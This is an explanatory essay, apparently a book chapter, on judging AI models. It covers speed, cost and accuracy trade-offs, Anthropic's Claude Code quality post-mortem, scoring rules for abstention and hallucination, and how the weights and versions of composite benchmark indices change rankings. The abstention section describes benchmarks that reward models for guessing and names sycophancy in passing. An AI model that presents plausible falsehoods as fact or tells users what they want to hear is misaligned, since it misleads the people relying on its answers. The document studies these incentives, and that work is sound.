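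Suppose a task takes ten minutes and costs $2 in standard mode. At its maximum speed, fast mode takes four minutes and costs $4, so the user pays $2 to save six minutes, or $20 for each hour saved. A programmer who earns $60 an hour and would otherwise sit waiting should pay for fast mode. A company that runs the same task overnight would pay double without benefiting from the speed. GPT-6 Astra's fast mode offers up to twice the speed at twice the price, or $24 per hour saved on the same task. Both advertised speeds are maximums, so each hour saved probably costs more than these figures.

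Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers, also affects accuracy. Mowshowitz quotes advice from Anthropic's developer blog that a faster setup can miss more, and that developers should first consider how long a person can wait. He finds this reasonable for anyone using a lot of tokens, but thinks that for smaller jobs it matters more not to have to spend time choosing models and settings at all.

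### Putting a value on each outcome

To choose between two options on the frontier, a user has to put accuracy, cost and time on one scale. A simple way is to estimate the net value of each answer in money:

net value = p·v − (1 − p)·e − c − w·t

Here p is the chance that the answer is right, v is the value of a right answer, and e is the harm from a wrong one. The price of the answer is c, t is the wait in seconds, and w is the value lost per second of waiting.

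Suppose system A is right 90% of the time, takes 60 seconds and costs $0.50 per answer, while system B is right 80% of the time, takes 5 seconds and costs $0.05. Suppose also that waiting costs half a cent per second, or $18 an hour.

For a small question, such as which menu a setting is in, a right answer might be worth $1 and a wrong one might do 50 cents of harm:

- A: 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.50 − 0.50 − 0.005 × 60 = $0.05
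- B: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.50 − 0.05 − 0.005 × 5 = $0.625

B wins easily. Now suppose the question is about a clause in a contract, where a right answer is worth $20 and a wrong one does $100 of harm:

- A: 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 − 0.50 − 0.30 = $7.20
- B: 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 − 0.05 − 0.025 = −$4.075, or about −$4.10

A is now the better system, and B is worse than using no system at all, even though only the stakes have changed.

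A is ten percentage points more accurate, and each extra right answer gains v and avoids e. But A costs 45 cents more, and the extra waiting costs another 27.5 cents. A is therefore the better choice whenever v + e is more than $7.25, however that total is split between v and e. Someone who doesn't know v and e exactly may still be confident about whether they add up to more than $7.25.

The result also depends on whose costs the formula includes. With a support chatbot, the company pays for the computation and the customer waits. If v + e is $6, A comes out 15 cents ahead when the company ignores the customer's time, but B comes out 12.5 cents ahead when the company includes it.

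This calculation handles some things badly. Errors differ in severity, and the sixtieth second of waiting may be far more annoying than the fifth. An error's harm also depends on whether anybody notices it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes* quotes a Reddit user who points out that a programmer working alongside a model sees a drop in quality and can correct course, while in an automated pipeline the damage may surface only several tasks later. The numbers for v and e will usually be guesses, but somebody who picks a system without writing them down is still guessing them implicitly.

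### Claude Code in March and April 2026

A developer that sets a default has to make this choice for all its users. The choice went wrong for Anthropic with Claude Code, a tool in which a Claude model reads and edits a programmer's files. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic's post-mortem from April 2026, traces a wave of complaints to three separate changes.

The first change was to reasoning effort. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February with the default effort set to high. Some users reported that the model thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much less delay on most tasks, so the company made medium the default on 4 March. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added a startup notice and a more visible effort selector,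 but most people stayed on medium. On 7 April it reversed the change because users said they would rather start with the stronger setting and turn it down for simple tasks.

Anthropic knew roughly what it was giving up in this trade-off but misjudged how much its users would mind, and it calls the decision "the wrong tradeoff". Most users kept the medium setting, but this is imperfect evidence that they were content, because people often leave a default alone without thinking about it. Complaints are imperfect evidence too, since users who liked the quicker replies had less reason to write in.

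The second change, which Anthropic released on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the reasons for each edit remain available to the model. The update was supposed to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, making the session quicker and cheaper to resume. Instead, it cleared the reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept working with less and less record of what it was doing, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools.

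The bug also interfered with the cache, which lets the system avoid processing the same text again, and Anthropic believes this is why some people hit their usage limits sooner than expected. The faulty version therefore produced worse work and used up more of the user's allowance, so nobody, whatever their priorities, had reason to prefer it to the version Anthropic meant to release. The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, partly because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause, and fixed it on 10 April.

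The update would have involved a trade-off even without the bug, because clearing the reasoning once still discards reasoning the model might have used. InfoQ quotes a commenter who suspected that Anthropic wanted to save money and that latency was "a convenient excuse". In its post, Anthropic gives latency and users' costs as reasons. The public evidence does not show how much Anthropic's own costs mattered.

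The third change limited the length of responses. Claude Opus 4.7 tends to write more than its predecessor, which helps on hard problems but uses more tokens. When Anthropic released it on 16 April, the company added a line to Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request. The line capped text between tool uses at 25 words and final replies at 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the limits on 20 April.

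The word limits also involved a trade-off, between brevity and code quality, but Anthropic didn't know it was giving up quality because its tests in April missed the loss. In March, its tests had detected a loss, but Anthropic misjudged how much it mattered to users. Better evaluations would have helped with the word limits, but could not by themselves have shown which effort setting users would want. A 3% drop on one of several evaluations is modest evidence, since some results will fall by chance, though finding it in two models makes chance a less likely explanation.

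The three changes reached different users on different dates, so together they looked like a general, erratic decline. At first, Anthropic struggled to distinguish the reports from ordinary variation in feedback. It has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and to gradually roll out any change that might make the model less capable.

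### When a system should decline to answer

The net-value example gave each system only two possible outcomes, right and wrong. A system can also abstain, for instance by replying "I don't know". This is where accuracy and helpfulness conflict most directly, because a model that never answers never makes a mistake, and is useless. (Helpfulness also differs from pleasing the user, which can turn into sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear.)

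Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that ordinary benchmarks encourage models to guess. They define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood that a model presents as fact. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A model that is 60% sure of an answer can expect 0.6 points from giving it and none from abstaining, and even a model that is 1% sure does better by guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth could give partial credit.

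They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, where t is a threshold that the evaluator chooses. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, so a model that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, and it should decline. A model that is 90% sure can expect 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, and it should answer. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty at this threshold as 2, which is a misprint. The 2026 version in *Nature* has 3.)

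*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) traces the idea of a threshold to work by C. K. Chow in 1970. The threshold also follows from the net-value formula. Once the system has spent the time and money, answering is worthwhile only if p·v exceeds (1 − p)·e, so p must exceed e/(v + e). That threshold is one third for the menu question and about 83% for the contract question.

System B's 80% accuracy is slightly too low for the contract. But that figure is an average over many questions, and B might do well if it could tell the easy ones from the hard ones. Suppose it is 98% likely to be right on half of them and 62% likely on the rest. If it answers only the first half, its average value rises from −$4.10 to about $8.70 per question, which is more than A's $7.20. A might also improve if it could abstain. The calculation gives an abstention a value of zero, but the value may be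 negative for a user who then has to phone a lawyer.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested how the scoring rule affects a method for reducing errors. The model answers a factual question twice and checks whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The researchers ran this on 4,326 questions with four leading models of the time, without telling the models anything about the scoring.

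| Model | Accuracy without check | Accuracy with check | Right minus wrong, without check | Right minus wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check lowered all four models' accuracy, but it raised their scores when each error carried a one-point penalty. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected a method that prevents many false answers.

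Kalai and colleagues then added the scoring rule to each question. The check now helped every model at every penalty, even zero, where the models used their second answer to improve their guess instead of abstaining. The models also abstained more as the threshold rose, though not enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have done better by answering nothing.

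Smaller models may barely respond to the threshold. Moon tested twelve versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. The models abstained because the prompt offered the option, regardless of the stakes. They came from four related families, and the result may not carry over to larger models, but it shows that a high abstention rate is poor evidence of good judgement.

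Stating a threshold is also somewhat artificial because, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, users rarely mention one. Their three outcomes leave no room for a hedged answer such as "probably March, but check". Evaluators must also decide which refusals count. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) separates refusals due to a lack of knowledge from those required by a safety policy, and argues that mixing them would muddle a measure of ability.

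### How AA-Omniscience scores abstention

Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark that puts a version of this idea into practice. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it as a test of factual knowledge without web search or other tools. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong. The current version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. A judge model marks each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted, and the main result is a net score:

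net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

Partial answers and abstentions score zero. A wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the model is more than 50% sure. Kalai and colleagues consider this scoring better than plain accuracy but point out that a 50% threshold will not suit every use. It is too low for the contract question and too high for the menu question.

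When the benchmark launched in November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but Claude 4.1 Opus, at 36%, had the highest net score (4.8) because it made fewer errors. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that refused every question would have come fourth, as Jackson and colleagues noted.

Models have improved a lot since then, although the questions have changed, so the scores are not directly comparable. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* now ranks Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, first on both measures, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67, compared with a net score of zero for a model that answers nothing.

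The benchmark's third measure, the hallucination rate, puts the models in a different order. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon, at medium effort, has the lowest rate at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, is third at 8%. Fable 5.2 gets far more questions right than LFM3-1.7B, but its hallucination rate must be near 57%, because its accuracy and net score imply that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and gave partial answers or abstained on about 9%.

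Which measure a user should follow depends on the stakes. Suppose a cautious model answers 60% of the questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 4%, so it gets only 1.6% of all questions wrong. Its net score would be about 58, well below Fable's. Leaving aside price and time, at the contract question's stakes the cautious model's answers would be worth about $10.40 per question and Fable's about $3.80. At the menu question's stakes, Fable's would be worth more, at 73 cents per question compared with 59. Artificial Analysis includes accuracy and the hallucination rate as separate components of its Intelligence Index, which preserves more of this information than the net score does, but it has to choose a weight for each.

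## What is decided when several scores are combined into one?

Artificial Analysis reports accuracy and the hallucination rate separately, but also combines them with eight other results into one Intelligence Index score. A composite index like this is a weighted sum of results from several benchmarks. Its makers must choose the tests, decide what counts as success on each, convert the results to a common scale and set the weights. Any of these choices can change which model ranks first.

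### Inside the Intelligence Index

Version 5.0.1, which Artificial Analysis introduced in November 2026, combines nine evaluations in four categories worth 25% each. (Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* already lists a v5.0.2, also with nine.)

| Category | Evaluation | What the model does | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Produces files for multi-week business projects | 15% |
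| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Completes workflows across simulated business apps | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Answers questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes the code of real open-source projects | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Completes computing tasks from a command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Carries out research workflows from a command line | 15% |
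| Science | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Solves research-level physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Answers factual questions without tools | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Answers very hard reasoning and knowledge questions | 10% |

Giving every category 25% is not neutral, because the balance between subjects depends on how Artificial Analysis sorted the tests. Terminal-Bench-Science uses the same command-line set-up as Terminal-Bench 4.0. If it were filed under coding, coding would make up 40% of the index and science 10%, and restoring the balance would mean changing most of the weights. Leaving something out of an index gives it a weight of zero. This index leaves out price, speed, speech and languages other than English, although Artificial Analysis measures them separately.

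How much each test affects the total depends on both its weight and how much scores vary between models. AA-Omniscience contributes accuracy, weighted at 10%, and the non-hallucination rate (100% minus the hallucination rate), weighted at 5%, so a one-point gain in accuracy raises the total twice as much as a one-point gain in the non-hallucination rate. But hallucination rates vary more between models. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, down from 92% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, while its accuracy was four points higher. At these weights, the lower hallucination rate adds about two points to the total and the higher accuracy adds 0.4.

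The weights given to accuracy and hallucination can also change which model ranks higher. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 at the start of September and measured an accuracy of 67.2%, against 65.4% for Fable 5, and a hallucination rate of 72.6%, against 63.6%. Fable 5.1 ranks higher on accuracy alone, the two models tie on the benchmark's net score, and Fable 5 leads under the index's weights, by 8.36 points to 8.09.

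AA-Briefcase scores need a further conversion because they are Elo ratings, which rise when a model's work beats other models' work in head-to-head comparisons. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, so a lead of 100 Elo points adds five percentage points on the test and 0.75 points on the index. If it divided by 1,000 instead, the same lead would count twice as much, even though the test's official weight would still be 15%.

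The Elo rating combines analytical quality, presentation and the share of rubric checks a model passes. In September, Fable 5.1 had 1,694 points and Claude Opus 5 had 1,685, effectively a tie. Fable 5.1 was 45 points ahead on analytical quality but 77 behind on presentation, so a consultant with a client meeting the next morning might well have preferred Opus 5.

### When one failure costs everything

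Several of the nine evaluations give no credit for work that fails in a particular way. AutomationBench-AA sets objectives, which the model has to achieve, and guardrails, which are conditions that hold at the start and that the model must not break. In a hypothetical task, the objective might be to refund one customer, and the guardrail might be to leave every other account unchanged. The model gets credit for the share of objectives it completes, but breaking any guardrail reduces its score for that task to zero.

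This rule makes avoiding damage a condition of good work, so success elsewhere cannot make up for damage. That seems right for software that acts on live accounts, but the rule ignores severity. A stray edit to a label, a thousand wrong refunds and doing nothing all get the same score, although doing nothing would clearly have been better than issuing the refunds.

FrontierCode has blocking checks for problems that would stop a project's maintainer from accepting a change. An attempt that fails any of them scores zero, and one that passes them all gets a weighted score across the rest of the rubric. Elegance therefore counts for nothing in code a maintainer would reject, on the grounds that nobody will use it. A programmer who wanted a first draft to repair by hand might still find that code useful.

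GDP.pdf is stricter still, because an answer counts only if it meets every criterion. Its 100 tasks have 1,275 criteria, or about thirteen each. If errors are independent, a model that meets each criterion 95% of the time would pass only about 51% of tasks. At 99% per criterion, it would pass about 88%.

The rule for combining scores can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one model meets twelve of thirteen criteria on every task, while another meets all thirteen on half the tasks and none on the rest. The first model leads by 92% to 50% on the average share of criteria met, which Artificial Analysis publishes as a secondary measure, but trails by 0% to 50% on the all-or-nothing measure. Someone who reviews every answer would probably prefer the first model, since each of its answers needs only one small repair. The all-or-nothing measure suits someone who cannot use an answer with any error.

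AutomationBench-AA gives partial credit, so a model's score can be well above the share of workflows it completes fully. In September, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6 Astra led with a score of 68.5% but completed every objective without a violation on only 41.6% of workflows.

These strict rules apply only within each test. The index is an ordinary average across tests, so a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5.0 in October, the best model on AutomationBench-AA, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 78%, which is worth 3.9 index points. If it had broken a guardrail on all 657 tasks, it would have lost those 3.9 points, but scoring 26 percentage points higher on FrontierCode would have restored its total. A business choosing software to run its accounts would be unlikely to accept that trade-off.

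### How weights choose a winner

Suppose system X scores 90 on knowledge and 60 on coding, and system Y scores 70 and 78. With equal weights, X wins by 75 to 74. If coding counts for 60%, Y wins by 74.8 to 72. The ranking depends on the weights, and both sets of weights are easy to defend.

The point at which the order flips is simple to find. If w is the weight on coding, then

X's total − Y's total = 20(1 − w) − 18w = 20 − 38w

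so X wins whenever coding counts for less than about 52.6%. Someone who thinks coding should count for a third can trust X's lead without settling on an exact figure, but someone who thinks "about half" has no clear winner. If one system dominated the other, there would be no such point.

The leaders on a real index can be less sensitive to weights than X and Y. At the launch of version 5.0, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 and GPT-6 Astra had 57. Opus was four percentage points ahead on FrontierCode and Astra was four ahead on Terminal-Bench-Science. Moving one percentage point of weight from the first test to the second therefore helps Astra by 0.08 points, and closing a one-point gap takes about 12.5 percentage points of weight. That is a large change, since it would leave FrontierCode with 2.5%. (The totals are rounded, so the true gap could be anywhere between zero and two points.)

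Small tests add uncertainty of a different kind. Astra's lead on Terminal-Bench-Science was 63% to 59%, which is about three tasks out of 70.

### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

One way to avoid setting weights is to count how many tests each system wins. With three systems, this can fail completely.

| | Coding | Knowledge | Writing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80 | 60 | 70 | 70.0 |
| Q | 70 | 80 | 65 | 71.7 |
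| R | 50 | 75 | 80 | 68.3 |

Suppose three systems, P, Q and R, are tested on coding, writing and knowledge. P beats Q on coding and writing, Q beats R on coding and knowledge, and R beats P on knowledge and writing. Each system loses to another on two of the three tests, so comparing them in pairs by majority of tests gives no overall winner.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. Arrow's theorem concerns rules that turn several voters' rankings into one, and for a leaderboard the tests are the voters. It asks four things of the rule:

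- It must produce a consistent ranking whatever the individual rankings are.
- If every test puts P above Q, the combined ranking must do so too.
- The combined order of P and Q must depend only on how the tests order those two.
- No single test may dictate the result.

With three or more systems, no rule meets all four conditions.

Average rank, a common alternative to counting wins, breaks the third condition. P comes first, third and second on the three tests, Q comes second, first and third, and R comes third, second and first, so all three have an average rank of two. If R's developer withdraws it, P takes the lead because it beats Q on two of the three tests, even though nothing about P or Q has changed.

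Arrow's theorem implies that every rule based only on rankings must fail in some possible case, but that case may never come up, so the theorem does not make leaderboards meaningless. If one system wins every test, any sensible rule will put it first. The theorem also does not apply directly to an index that averages scores, because scores show the size of each lead. In the table above, Q has the highest average with or without R, since its 20-point lead over P on knowledge outweighs two smaller defeats.

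Averaging works only if a point on one test is comparable to a point on another, and deciding that they are comparable is a value judgement. Amartya Sen showed in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) that using numerical scores does not avoid Arrow's result when each voter's scale is arbitrary. Artificial Analysis had to choose a scale for AA-Briefcase, for example, and used a divisor of 2,000. It also freezes a model's Elo rating when the model joins the index, so models added later cannot reorder those already on it.

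Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt applied this way of thinking to AI in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (2024). They measured how much the ranking of models differs between a benchmark's tasks, which they call diversity, and how much the combined ranking shifts after changes that ought to be irrelevant. Across seven benchmarks that combine scores and eleven that combine rankings, the more diverse ones were more sensitive to such changes.

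For example, suppose somebody replaces half of the knowledge questions given to X and Y with ones that no system can answer. X's knowledge score falls from 90 to 45 and Y's from 70 to 35. X still leads on knowledge, but by 10 points instead of 20, and with equal weights Y now wins overall by 56.5 to 52.5. If X had also been ahead on coding, the unanswerable questions could not have changed the order.

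Zhang and Hardt's trade-off is an empirical pattern, inspired by Arrow's theorem but not implied by it. It still suggests that it is hard to make an index both broad and stable. An index made of nine near-identical coding tests would give a stable ranking but measure little besides coding. In version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index, six different models lead at least one of the nine evaluations, so the overall order is probably quite sensitive to the details of the index.

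### Five versions in ten months

Artificial Analysis has often changed those details. The table leaves out minor revisions. It lists the category weights in this order: knowledge work (called "agents" before October), coding, science and general.

| Version (2026) | Main additions and upgrades | Removed or replaced | Category weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, January | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience, CritPt | MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench, AIME 2025 | 25, 25, 25, 25 |
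| 4.1, June | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking, new version of GDPval-AA | Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom, IFBench | 34, 24, 24, 18 |
| 4.2, September | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf | GPQA Diamond | 30, 20, 20, 30 |
| 4.3, September | Terminal-Bench 4.0, AutomationBench-AA | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | 30, 20, 20, 30 |
| 5.0, October | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond, CritPt v2 | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR, Humanity's Last Exam | 25, 25, 25, 25 |

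The working definition of quality can change within months. GDPval-AA, which tests work from 44 occupations, had the largest weight in June, at 20%. Its weight was 10% in September, and by the end of October the test was no longer included.

Some tests were removed because they were saturated, meaning that the leading models all did so well that the test no longer separated them. Artificial Analysis found this with IFBench in June. For the same reason, the hard subset of CritPt v2 leaves out 30 of 70 problems that seven leading models had solved on every attempt. Removing saturated tests and problems makes the index better at separating the best models, but abilities that all of them share gradually drop out of the total. A score of 58 therefore does not mean that a model can do 58% of anything in particular.

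Artificial Analysis (2026) gave realism and resistance to gaming as further reasons for version 4.2, which doubled the weight on private test material to 40%.

A revision can also change how quality is measured while barely changing its definition. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the judge models for three evaluations and updated a fourth. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points, more than the gap between first and second place in October.

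### Fable 5.1 against Astra

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both came out around the beginning of September, as the index was changing. Artificial Analysis published results from two versions of the index, one showing a clear lead for Fable and the other a tie. All the figures below are for the models' maximum effort setting.

| Version | Fable 5.1 score | Astra score | Fable 5.1 cost per task | Astra cost per task |
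|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | 66 | 61 | $3.76 | $1.67 |
| 4.3 | 53 | 53 | $7.63 | $3.26 |
| 5.0 | Outside the top three | 57 | $13.04 | $6.24 |

Artificial Analysis' model page, *GPT-6 Astra (max)*, lists Astra's score as 61 and cites version 4.1.1. On 4 September, under version 4.2, Fable was still first and Astra second. By 9 September, Artificial Analysis reported a tie at 53 under version 4.3. In October, Astra was second, behind the newer Opus 5.5, and GPT-6.1 Sol was third with 55.

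In eight weeks, Fable went from five points ahead of Astra to level with it and then behind. Its score fell by 13 points in the first nine days, and the average cost of a task more than tripled by the end of October, mostly because the tasks were different.

The published results explain part of the shift in September. Astra led Fable by seven percentage points on both Terminal-Bench 4.0 and GDP.pdf, each weighted at 10%, so the two tests gave it an advantage of about 1.4 index points. It also led on AutomationBench-AA. The weight of GDPval-AA, where Fable 5.1 had set the record, fell by half. One change favored Fable, which led on the newly added AA-Briefcase, weighted at 15%.

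None of this is evidence that Artificial Analysis wanted Astra to catch up. It had been planning the new tests for months, and says it held some back to keep the index stable during major launches. But anyone who quotes a score from this index should also give the version, and the difference between scores from two versions has no clear meaning. Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index in October to track models over time on a continuous scale.

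### Epoch's index and its parts

The research group Epoch AI builds its composite differently. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, puts results from many benchmarks on one scale for comparing models over time. Its statistical model treats a benchmark score roughly as follows:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch estimates all three from the scores, so models don't all need to be tested on the same benchmarks, and nobody has to set a weight for each benchmark by hand. A very easy benchmark has little influence on the ranking of the best models, because the curve is almost flat at their level.

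People still choose which benchmarks go in, and the formula assumes that one number can describe a model's capability. Epoch's own sub-indices, which use benchmarks from a single field, show what that assumption leaves out. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reported these scores:

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall ECI | 166 | 164 |
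| Software engineering | 164 | 167 |

Astra also set a record of 170 in mathematics. A software company that picked the model with the higher overall score would have picked the one that did worse on software engineering.

ECI scores can also change without a new version. By 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) listed Astra at 169 and Fable 5.1 at 166 in *The Epoch Brief*. The models were the same, so Epoch had probably added results and re-estimated the scale. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some scores on the cybersecurity sub-index rest on only a few tests.

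A third composite, the SemiAnalysis benchmark described in *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), is based on an openly economic view of what matters. It covers eleven fields, including chip design, law, finance and biology. Kan, Megalaa and Patel left out government, real estate and insurance because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors where the best models pay for themselves. This is a reasonable choice for an investor, but it gives no weight to the work of a city council.

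In a later round, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but rated it bad at software engineering. Epoch's index showed the same split for the previous Astra.

### Is a single number worth having?

Artificial Analysis says its index has limitations and may not suit every use, but calls it "a more useful synthesis comparison between language models than any other metric". There is a decent case for such a number. The site covers more than 600 models, and no buyer will read nine results for each of them. Averaging also smooths out some of the luck in small tests. Without a total from independent evaluators, many people would rely on the results each developer chose to advertise, which would be worse.

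A total also loses less information when abilities are correlated. A model that is far ahead on one test is usually strong on the others, so if two models are 20 points apart, almost any sensible weighting will put them in the same order. In October, Opus 5.5 scored 58 and the best open-weight model scored 32, and no plausible view of how much physics problems should count would close that gap.

The usual reply is that buyers mostly compare models with close scores, where the weights, the version and the judge model can all change the order. Fable 5.1 and Astra both scored 53 points, but Fable 5.1 did better on AA-Briefcase and on SciCode, a scientific coding test, while Astra did better on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench-AA and cost less than half as much per task. The tie is arithmetically correct, but a buyer who looked only at the combined score would miss these differences, which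 are relevant to the choice.

The reply is a good argument against using a total to make the final decision, but a much weaker one against publishing it. A buyer can use the total to narrow 600 models to five, then apply their own weights to the separate results, which Artificial Analysis also publishes. Raschka's online gallery of model designs similarly shows the official total on each card, next to a profile across the four categories.

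Someone still has to decide what belongs in the total. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, argues that the field has a much clearer method for raising scores than for creating meaningful benchmarks at the frontier. A high total also cannot show that a model is good enough for a given job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch's own tasks. None of them, including the two at the top of ECI, met the standard for an employee.

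## How can a result be changed by choosing the definition?

A claim that one AI system is better than another can go from true to false without either system changing. Fable 5.1 lost its lead over Astra in September 2026 partly because Artificial Analysis changed the contents and weights of its index. Someone who wants a particular winner can make such a change on purpose, and even without a composite index, redefining one word can be enough.

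### Keeping the praise and changing the meaning

The philosopher C. L. Stevenson gave an example of this in 1938, which ICAR's *Definition (4)* recounts. A and B are discussing a mutual friend. A points out that the friend has little education and unpolished conversation, and concludes that he lacks culture. B doesn't dispute these facts, but replies that culture in the true sense means imaginative sensitivity and originality, which the friend has in abundance.

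Stevenson called B's move a persuasive definition. B changes what "culture" refers to (its descriptive meaning) but keeps the approval it expresses (its emotive meaning). Stevenson thought people did this "consciously or unconsciously", usually by making a vague word more precise. The move is hard to object to because anyone who writes a working definition also makes a vague word more precise. According to the encyclopedia article *Persuasive definition*, Stevenson held that "to choose a definition is to plead a cause", provided the word is strongly emotive, as "good", "intelligent" and "best" are.

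OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". In the company's own results table, Astra scores 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, behind three Claude models, the highest of which scores 65.7. OpenAI could reasonably reply that it meant something else by intelligence, such as solving unfamiliar puzzles or doing research mathematics, where Astra had set records. But people who read only the headline would see the praise without knowing which meaning OpenAI intended.

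Selective definition means choosing, among defensible definitions, the one that gives the result the chooser wants. Someone who defines quality as originality because they sincerely admire it is not doing this. The chooser needs some idea of how the results will come out, and several definitions that give different results. AI evaluations allow many such definitions because an evaluator has to decide what counts as success, on what scale, for which system, and under what conditions.

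### What counts as success

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, one of the models then behind ChatGPT. They gave both versions 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a programming practice website, and submitted the replies unedited to the site's automatic checker. The checker accepted 52% of the March replies but only 10% of the June ones. Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 had become much worse.

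The June version had started wrapping its code in formatting marks, which tell a chat window to display the text as code. Python treats those marks as an error, so correct programs failed if the marks were left in. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that the study showed a change in behaviour, which readers had mistaken for a loss of capability. When Chen and colleagues later removed the extra text and checked the programs again, the June version passed 70% of the problems and the March version still passed 52%. The same replies show either a fall of 42 percentage points or a rise of 18, depending on whether the extra text is removed before testing.

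Both rules are defensible. A company whose software fed replies straight into Python would have found its product broken in June, and Chen and colleagues were partly concerned with such users. A programmer who copied code out of a chat window would have noticed only that more of it worked. The mistake was to conclude from results under the strict rule that GPT-4 had got worse at programming.

Narayanan and Kapoor also criticised the study's mathematics test, which asked whether numbers were prime. GPT-4's accuracy had dropped from 97.6% to 2.4%, but every number in the test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. When Chen and colleagues added an equal number of non-prime numbers, the drop was from 84% to 51%. GPT-4 still did worse in June, but the near-total collapse had come from the choice of questions.

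### The scale

Researchers once reported that some abilities, which they called emergent, appear suddenly as language models grow, with small models scoring near zero and larger ones succeeding. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from the metric.

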